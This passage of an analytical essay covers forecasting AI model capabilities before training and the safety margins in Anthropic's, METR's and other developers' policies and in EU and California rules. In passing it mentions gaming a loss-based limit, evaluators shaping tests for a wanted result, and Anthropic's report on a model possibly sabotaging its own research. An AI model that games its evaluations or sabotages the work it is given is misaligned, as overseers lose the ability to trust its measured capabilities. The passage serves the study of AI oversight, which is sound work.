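Suppose small models begin to beat chance at a loss of 2.4 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, 2.3 after 2,000 and 2.2 after 500. If α is 1, each fourfold reduction in data lowers the required loss by 0.1, so a model given only five examples, as in an ordinary test, would need a loss of about 1.87. A planned model with a loss of 2.1 would fail that test, but anyone with 500 good examples could fine-tune it to beat chance. Snell and colleagues wanted to predict the result of the ordinary test, but the result after fine-tuning may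 matter more for a safety case.

On four standard tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge, the formulas predicted to within 0.1 units of loss the point where scores began to rise. In some cases this required only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point, but a developer's next run may use more than four times the compute of its existing models. The formulas aim to predict when an ability appears, and are less suited to predicting how good the model will then become. Applying them to a dangerous task would take hundreds of good examples, which may be difficult to obtain and risky to collect. They also don't account for tools or scaffolds unless the small models can use these too.

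### From general benchmarks to agent tasks

Agent tests are expensive, and many older models have no scores on them, but almost every model has scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses those scores to predict results on harder tests. It compares 77 base models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single weighted average captures nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages together capture about 97%.

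The next step is to fit a formula that converts these averages, P₁ to P₃, into a score S on the harder test:

ln(S/(1 − S)) = α + β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + β₃P₃

Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tests with a formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. They could also predict how much chain of thought and majority voting would help larger models. A forecaster can estimate the gain from a technique by fitting one curve to results with it and another to results without it. The gap between the curves can change as models improve, which is more realistic than multiplying by the same factor at every scale.

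GPT-4 already existed, so its general benchmark scores could go into the formula. For a planned model, a forecaster has to predict those scores too. Within one model family, the scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But a new family may use compute more or less efficiently, and nobody can measure this until the developer has trained some of its models.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, looked for a substitute that is available before training. They compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores from either pre-training compute or release date. Some predicted the score directly, and others first predicted a general measure of ability, either Ruan and colleagues' first average or an Elo rating, which is based on people choosing between two models' answers. They repeatedly fitted each method to older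 models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models in all. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through the first average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as larger runs. These forecast errors come from ordinary benchmarks and only a few frontier models, so they may be larger for agent tasks. Each step can also fail separately. For example, a new kind of post-training may improve agent performance much more than chat answers, and a formula fitted to older models would not account for the difference.

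### Counting the same gain twice

As an example, the table shows the time horizons, in hours, of three models released a year apart, with different amounts of elicitation. It also shows the time horizons a fourth would have if the same growth continued.

| Elicitation | First model | Second model | Third model | Forecast for the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold at release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
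| Best methods known at release | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Best methods known a year later | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 |

Elicitation eventually triples each model's horizon, from the first row to the last. The middle row already includes the doubling that good elicitation provides at release, so a forecaster who extends that row to get 27 hours needs to multiply only by the later factor of 1.5, which gives 40.5 hours. Tripling the 27 hours would count the doubling twice and give 81 hours.

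The middle row also allows for some methods that do not exist yet. The third model benefited from techniques invented after the second came out, and extending the trend assumes that people will keep inventing them at the same rate until the fourth model is released. The forecast does not cover techniques invented after that, or the larger inference budgets that falling prices will allow.

Real records are less consistent, because evaluators don't put the same effort into every model. Suppose well-elicited horizons would have been 2, 4 and 8 hours, but early evaluators were inexperienced and recorded 1, 3 and 8. The horizon then seems to grow by a factor of 2.8 per model, and the forecast for the next model is about 23 hours instead of 16. Some of the apparent growth comes from evaluators gaining experience, and that gain can't be repeated. A trend measured at small token budgets can instead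 underestimate growth, since AISI found faster progress at large budgets.

Even a change of testing software can affect a model's score. When METR moved to a new system, it reran five models on the same tasks and got significantly lower scores for two of them, with o3's estimated time horizon falling from 94 minutes to 78. A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by rerunning old models with one standard of elicitation, if those models are still available.

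The other methods need different adjustments for elicitation. Adding an elicitation gain to a forecast for plain models avoids double counting if the underlying scores come from plain models, but the scores of released chat models already include gains from their developers' post-training. A forecast based on fine-tuning small models covers only the techniques that researchers applied to those models. A forecast from general benchmarks includes whatever elicitation went into the agent scores used to fit its formula.

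### How did earlier forecasts turn out?

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. The difference could be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold.

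| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench, on machine-learning research | 0.73 | No forecast |

Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest public models in January 2026, scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 77.6% in the more elaborate OpenHands. The low forecast was about 23 points too low. The high forecast was about 9 points too high by this comparison, though a better scaffold than OpenHands could reduce that error.

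The larger mistake was in the predicted effect of elicitation. The forecasts differed by 33 points, but the two scaffolds' scores differed by less than one. By then developers had trained their models in many of the skills that scaffolds used to supply. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their method left out reasoning models' use of extra inference compute. The comparison isn't exact, because the 50-message limit probably lowered their simple scaffold's scores. Still, adding the predicted 33 points to Opus 4.5's score in mini-SWE-agent would have given a forecast success rate of 110%.

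Time-horizon forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent progress looked faster.

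Within weeks of the forecast, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Even at the slow doubling time of 196 days, 12 hours in early February would become about 38 hours by the end of December, close to the top of the predicted range. Cotra's new guess for the end of December was more than 100 hours.

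The 12-hour estimate alone would not justify such a large revision, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 would have been no better than its predecessor. METR could tell that the horizon was long but could not estimate it precisely, because it had only 19 software tasks that it expected to take a person more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra also relied on agents' success with very large, precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler.

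METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially and describes the earlier trend as a doubling every four months, close to METR's figure of 131 days.

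Models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The horizon trend may therefore be reasonable for forecasting how well models write exploits, which a program can check, but poor for forecasting how well they plan research whose results take months to arrive.

Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is finding out how long people take on the tasks. By January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much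 as people usually differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size shifts the date when the trend crosses an 8-hour threshold by about five months.

Converting general benchmark scores to time horizons adds another source of error. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that the extrapolations greatly overestimate real ability. The gap may also reflect the difference between messy company work and self-contained test tasks. Some dangerous tasks, such as finding a flaw in a copied program, are more like the test tasks.

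### What can pre-training loss predict?

Developers can predict a planned model's pre-training loss much better than they can predict its abilities. To measure it, they give the model text it has not seen and record the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each token that came next. Over N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

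In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure for safety standards. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Loss suits such a rule because a developer can estimate before training whether a run will cross the limit.

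That estimate has to come from the planned run, since loss does not fall at a steady rate. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Over the following six months, loss would fall by 0.011 on the old trend and by 0.078 on the new one. Estimates of the acceleration range from about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

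An outsider using only the dates would have missed this change, but OpenAI may have expected it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, small runs with the new methods could have revealed much of the improvement in advance.

Even a correct forecast of loss doesn't show what the finished model will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

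In a reply to Pachocki, Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's own models illustrate the first problem. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140, according to Kaplan's figures as reported by 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

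A limit could even stop the wrong model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score on that index, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A developer could also game the limit by training a model never to write the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could otherwise be as capable as any other. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's objections, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

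Loss can also improve quickly without a matching jump in capability scores. Neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If developers improve that skill at a different pace from pre-training, loss and capability scores will change at different rates. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the large gains that reasoning models made at nearly constant loss.

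Loss is more useful for forecasting when combined with the date of post-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* does this for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula using base-model loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. Among models with equal base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half the rate for the best open-weight models overall, so if the result carries over to closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

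Going by the same figure, someone who stole an old base model and kept up with open-weight developers' post-training might gain roughly 6.9 points in a year on Epoch AI's index. That is slightly more than the gain from GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, to GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2 six months later. The estimate comes from comparing different models, though, and newer base models may have been easier to train further in ways that their loss doesn't show. Ivanov's models also came from developers with large training budgets, so a thief with less money would probably gain less.

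## What margins have been adopted?

No forecast of a model's capability is exact, so a developer has to decide how far below a threshold the predicted or measured capability must be before work can go ahead. Anthropic (2023) aimed for a factor of six in effective compute in the first version of its safety policy. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), dropped that number, and later versions have not restored it. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies mainly on regular public reports about risk. METR's example protocol from 2024 instead adjusts a measured score for whatever the developer plans to do next.

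| Rule | What the evaluator measures | Size of the margin | What triggers a new test or report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Success on tasks that give early warning of danger | A factor of six in effective compute | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | During and after training |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Whether the model is far enough below each threshold | No number | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated enhancements | Mostly after training |
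| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Overall risk from models in use | No number | Three to six months, or sooner for a much more capable model | Once a model is in public or internal use |
| METR's example protocol (2024) | Time horizon on a set of tasks | Depends on the planned action | A decision to keep, use, release or scale up a model | On an existing model, including before training a larger one |

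### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security and deployment measures. Anthropic placed its models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the measures for that level were ready.

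A developer can't stop a training run at exactly the right capability, because testing takes time and happens only at intervals. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the level of concern, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning level and the level of concern. It also committed to testing after every fourfold increase. If a model falls just short of the warning level in one test, its effective compute could be almost four times that level by the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for training that continues while the evaluators work.

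The buffer's main purpose was thus to cover growth during training, while other rules dealt with most elicitation gains. Anthropic defined a level 3 model as one that was dangerous either immediately or after further post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost. This definition would have covered most techniques known in 2023, by Davidson and colleagues' estimates, but not reasoning training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's.

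The scoring rules for autonomous tasks also allowed for later improvement. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought people could easily improve a model that already succeeded 10% of the time. A model with a 10% success rate would pass about 65% of the time, and one with a 2% success rate would pass about 18% of the time. A model that passed half the tasks reached the warning level. Each attempt could cost up to roughly $1,000, about the price of eight hours of an expert's work, and evaluators were to raise that budget to allow for known improvements they hadn't yet built. The $1,000 limit is generous by current standards, at roughly a hundred times the average cost of an attempt in AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens.

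Anthropic planned to test every three months to catch new fine-tuning methods and tools. The buffer had to cover whatever appeared between tests, along with any weakness in the tests themselves. For example, Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning before testing a partly trained model and to rely on the buffer to cover the rest of its post-training. If the company later found that a model already in use could pass the warning tests with better elicitation, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks in existing uses. It expected that the buffer would usually make complete withdrawal unnecessary.

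Whether a factor of six was enough depends on how fast post-training gains accumulate. In version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that a year of these gains was equivalent to tripling training compute. At that rate, three months of gains are equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 1.3. If effective compute also quadruples between two tests and the two effects multiply, the total increase is a factor of about 5.3, just under six. A single large advance such as reasoning training could still exceed the buffer.

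The rules that applied before training were much weaker. Anthropic promised to forecast each planned model's capabilities, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level, but these forecasts were internal, non-binding, and meant to inform executives and the board. Version 1.0 required level 3 security before the company trained a level 3 model, but a test during training triggered this requirement, so a forecast alone could not stop a run from starting.

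Anthropic expected to revise the numbers. For higher safety levels, it suggested testing after every doubling of effective compute, or using a larger buffer to account for the pace of post-training and elicitation research.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers. In one risk area, the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

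Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who had helped implement the policy later said, more precisely, that the under-elicitation had been significant but the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's decisions about those models. However, the company was relying on a large gap it had not measured properly, which would not work for a model closer to a threshold.

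Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule with more general requirements. Anthropic explained that new research can make specific methods outdated, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. The company still described a predictable buffer as a goal.

Under Anthropic's new rules, a short preliminary assessment determined whether a model needed full testing. A model needed full testing if its effective compute on relevant tasks had risen at least fourfold since the last fully tested model, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted elicitation gains in months because it had no good way to measure their effect. It doubled the interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more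 thorough testing and better methods.

A longer interval between tests can shrink the elicitation gap by giving evaluators more time to elicit a model's capabilities, but more later gains can also accumulate before the next test. If enhancements yield a threefold gain per year, they multiply capability by about 1.7 over six months, compared with 1.3 over three. On these figures, the longer interval makes sense if the extra time lets evaluators find improvements that add more than another factor of 1.3. However, six months of gains combined with a fourfold rise in effective compute give a factor of about 6.9, which would have exceeded the old buffer.

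Version 2.0 required an argument instead of a numerical margin. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A technique was widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without building much of its own infrastructure or having confidential information. This standard allowed for the possibility that someone would modify the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, or steal it, in the months after testing.

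Evaluators had to match the resources of realistic attackers, which meant testing models without safety training and considering scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to make informal forecasts of how much training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

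Both qualifications in the standard exclude important gains. Reasoning training would have been a surprising advance to most forecasters in 2023. Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5 took far more computing power and data than a moderately resourced group is likely to have. A state that stole a model could make similar improvements, and the level 2 security standard was designed only to stop most opportunistic attackers.

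Critics of version 2.0 objected that Anthropic had replaced verifiable commitments with its own judgement, and that it could relax its criteria as models approached a threshold. They also noted that it promised to run preliminary assessments "routinely" without saying how often. In its defence, the old numbers were less firm than they looked. The five autonomy tasks in version 1.0 were only placeholders, and the sixfold buffer was a target that was not attempted in one set of tests.

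Version 2.0 also had no rule for planned models. Two of its rules could restrict later training, but both depended on the capabilities of an existing model. If a model required level 3 security and Anthropic did not yet have it, the company would monitor later models during pre-training and pause any that became as capable. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

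### From thresholds to risk reports

By early 2026, it had become harder to show that models were far below the thresholds. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was one of its thresholds for AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Instead of relying only on the claim that the model was below the threshold, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

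Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, mainly for a reason that had little to do with measurement. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), the company argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore stopped promising to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable, and turned some of its commitments into industry-wide recommendations.

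Williams and Freund also write that crossing a threshold under the old policy would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A larger margin makes this problem worse, because the company has to act earlier and on weaker evidence of danger.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, each report covers all its publicly available models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. The company must describe its evidence about capabilities and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.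 For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses them.

Anthropic's policy no longer includes a numerical buffer, a fixed compute interval or a minimum elicitation effort. Only new or newly assessed models trigger extra reports, so if outsiders find a scaffold that greatly improves a model already in use, Anthropic does not have to publish anything until the next regular report, which could be six months away. A report can rely on information up to 30 days old, so the public analysis of an existing model may be about seven months out of date before a new one replaces it.

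The reports mostly don't cover planned models, but two provisions are forward-looking. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. For example, if progress had been equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold increase a year. Anthropic can therefore treat the threshold as crossed based on a forecast, before any model has caused such an increase. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it is about to build a model beyond that threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

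Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. They also object that Anthropic largely judges its own progress, because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Their overall view is more favourable than their first reaction. They think it is better to admit that the company would probably not have paused than to keep a promise it would not follow, and they value the inclusion of internal models.

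The reports are an improvement for elicitation gains only if Anthropic uses them to state how much it expects its existing models to improve. The policy calls for Anthropic to describe its plans for continuing to monitor risks, but not to give such an estimate.

### METR's adjusted score

METR's protocol is closer to what a developer needs before training, because the decisions it covers include whether to build a larger model. Its adjustment can allow for a planned increase in compute or a number of months of elicitation.

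The score comes from tasks in seven levels of difficulty. Level 0 tasks take a person 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks take 4 to 16 minutes, and each further level is four times as long as the last. The evaluator adds up the average success rates at all the levels and converts the sum, L, into a time horizon in hours:

L = s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model completes every level 0 task, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. These success rates sum to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised the success rate by 25 percentage points at both level 3 and level 4, the sum would rise by half a level. A full level multiplies the horizon by four, so half a level would double it to about 3.4 hours.

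The formula makes it easy to express a margin as a multiple of the horizon, but METR did not say what that multiple should be. It referred to its GPT-4 experiment for rough estimates of elicitation gains and suggested measuring how the score rises with compute and elicitation effort. Until someone does this, evaluators who want to allow for six months of elicitation have to choose the multiple themselves.

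METR offered one provisional limit, a horizon of 1 hour, which it described as very conservative. If a model's horizon is below that, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or training a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. Because the limit already allows for a fourfold scale-up, a developer whose model scores 50 minutes does not need to adjust the score for one.

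The 0.1% figure comes from an example of how much risk to accept. If a company should have less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over its lifetime, each of its next few scale-ups may need to carry less than a 0.1% chance. METR noted that even this is much more risk than most industries tolerate, and did not recommend it.

Developers can no longer use the limit to clear a frontier model. METR later used a different method to estimate Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours. When a model exceeds the limit, METR often advises pausing to develop better tests before adopting expensive safeguards, because the protocol is only an early warning and the danger may not be real. METR also warned that a developer under pressure might design the new tests to give the result it wanted, and suggested independent scrutiny of any changes.

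METR designed the protocol to take about a month and cost less than $2 million. If a developer's team can't greatly improve a model's performance in that month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. However, general progress in building agents may later make such gains easy.

### How other companies allow for later gains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was how a company accounts for post-training enhancements when it assesses a model. A company could earn credit by documenting how it includes them in its measurements, or by stating a safety margin for later enhancements and justifying the margin's size with forecasts based on past progress. The margin should also reflect the kind of model,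 because users can often improve reasoning models simply by paying for more inference.

The table shows the scores on this criterion and on two related ones.

| Company | Elicitation matches what attackers could do | Regular retesting | Allowance for post-training enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
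| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No company scored above 50% for how it allowed for post-training gains. Anthropic earned its score by considering widely accessible enhancements when it decided whether a model was near a threshold. Microsoft promised to retest models at least every six months to measure progress in fine-tuning and tools. Both companies recognise that a model can improve after release, but neither specifies how much improvement to allow for between tests.

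OpenAI's framework has a capability level above High, called Critical, at which the company committed to halt further development. For AI that improves itself, one of OpenAI's thresholds is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework the best score for elicitation because it described several methods in detail, but they gave it no credit for regular retesting. Without a retesting schedule, OpenAI's written commitments do little to ensure that it will notice later gains.

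Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels correspond to a heightened risk of severe harm. The company got partial credit for elicitation, but its commitment to regular retesting was weak. It did better than any other company at considering risks that don't show up in a model's test results, such as its own progress in speeding up AI research. It also said it might update its safety cases after monitoring models in use, but only if it considered this necessary.

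Naver, a South Korean technology company, committed to retest every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. It scored 90% for this schedule and zero for its allowance for later gains. Frequent retesting limits how long such gains can go unnoticed, so Naver's policy may offer some protection against them despite the zero, at least while the weights are secure.

Another gap is the limited attention to falling inference prices. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring external changes in risk, including the falling cost of elicitation. Meta scored somewhat higher because it acknowledged that money may become less of a barrier to misuse over time.

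These grades measure what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may do more or less in practice, and that scoring involves judgement. For example, Anthropic's first policy contained a specific buffer, but some of the company's tests weren't designed to establish it. The grades also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic got full marks for retesting because its policy then set intervals by both time and compute. Version 3.4 keeps a time limit for reports but has no compute interval.

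A company's overall score is almost no evidence of its safety margin, because the criterion for post-training enhancements makes up only 0.75% of that score. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

### The European requirement

The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and later improvements, but leaves its size to the developer. Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories have to give their safety frameworks to the European AI Office. The office can therefore ask how a company arrived at its margin.

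Suppose a company's threshold is a time horizon of 8 hours. It estimates that another team could raise the model's measured horizon by a factor of 1.6 with existing methods, and that new methods will raise it by a further factor of 2.5. The measured horizon would have to be no more than 2 hours (8/(1.6 × 2.5)). The company could check both estimates against how much people eventually improved on the measured horizons of its earlier models.

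Few developers can make this check, because it requires results from old models that evaluators retested with newer methods. The margin is also added to an assessed capability, so for a planned model the developer would have to allow for forecast error too.

California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their own frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Regulators could more easily show that a developer had broken a commitment to a sixfold buffer than a promise to stay sufficiently far below a threshold, so the law could discourage companies from putting numbers in their frameworks. Anthropic now handles its legal obligations in separate documents, so its voluntary policy may not be the one that regulators enforce.

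## Should a pre-training case add a fixed margin?

A fixed margin would apply the same allowance to every planned model. For example, a company might start a run only if the model would stay below each threshold even with post-training gains equivalent to five times its training compute. A board could apply this rule before training, and a regulator could check it. But the rule would treat a hosted model with tight limits the same as one whose weights anyone can download.

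### Why set one number in advance?

By the time a developer writes a pre-training case, it has usually reserved the computing power and made plans that depend on the model. If it can choose a new margin for each run, its forecasters will be under pressure to justify a small one. A margin published earlier is harder to reduce, because outsiders can see when the developer departs from it.

METR similarly wanted its 2024 protocol to have rules that a developer could state in advance, that left little to the judgement of a small group, and that an outside evaluator could audit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* likewise argues that rules are usually public and short, so third parties can check them and companies know more clearly what the law requires. A regulator who judges each safety case on its merits has to rely on subjective judgement, and may sometimes approve an inadequate case.

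Davidson and colleagues recommend a buffer for a different reason. They argue that evaluators should treat a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound, because later enhancements may raise it. Protective measures should therefore start at a capability level below the one that causes concern. This supports having a margin, but not using the same one everywhere, and they don't propose a size.

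Supporters of a fixed margin can also argue that nobody has good enough data to do better. Few evaluators have gone back to old models to measure how much they improved, so a margin tailored to one model may look more precise than it is.

Opponents reply that a fixed multiplier leaves the developer free to choose the number it multiplies. The developer can lower its forecast by assuming a smaller token budget, a weaker scaffold or a slower trend. To prevent this, the rule also has to fix the token budget, the standard of elicitation and the success rate that defines the horizon. Supporters can accept these additions, because an auditor can still check the longer rule.

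### Why might one number fit badly?

Capabilities improve at different speeds in different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon in self-driving was doubling about every 20 months. These rates compare successive models, but if gains on a single model varied as much, a threefold margin would last about six months where the horizon doubles every four months, and more than two and a half years in self-driving.

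The effect of a larger budget also depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more of the Cybench hacking challenges when they could spend more. On BOTS v1, a defensive test in which agents search security logs, higher spending did not reliably raise scores. Agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing a key field or skipping a check. A margin large enough for hacking could therefore be needlessly strict for tasks in which the model can't detect its own errors.

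Access matters at least as much, since a customer can change only the prompts and scaffold, while someone who steals the weights can also retrain them. The right margin also changes between generations of models. Forecasters working from 2024 results expected elaborate scaffolds to add 33 points on one software test, but by 2026 such scaffolds added less than one point. Over roughly the same period, newer models became much better at using large token budgets. A margin based on the 2024 results would therefore have been too large for scaffolds and too small for extra inference compute.

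*Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that a rule can lock in outdated practices and gives developers no reason to do more than it requires. It concludes that specific rules should not be the main approach because frontier AI changes too fast and experts understand it too poorly, though regulators could add them for better-understood risks.

One reply from supporters is to set the margin for the worst credible case, because a margin that is too small could contribute to a catastrophe, which is worse than delaying a useful model with one that is too large. But the worst-case margin may be very large. With a 40-hour threshold and a fiftyfold margin, a company could train only models with a forecast below 48 minutes, and METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours. The rule would reject almost every frontier run, so it couldn't help a board tell a more dangerous run from a less dangerous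 one.

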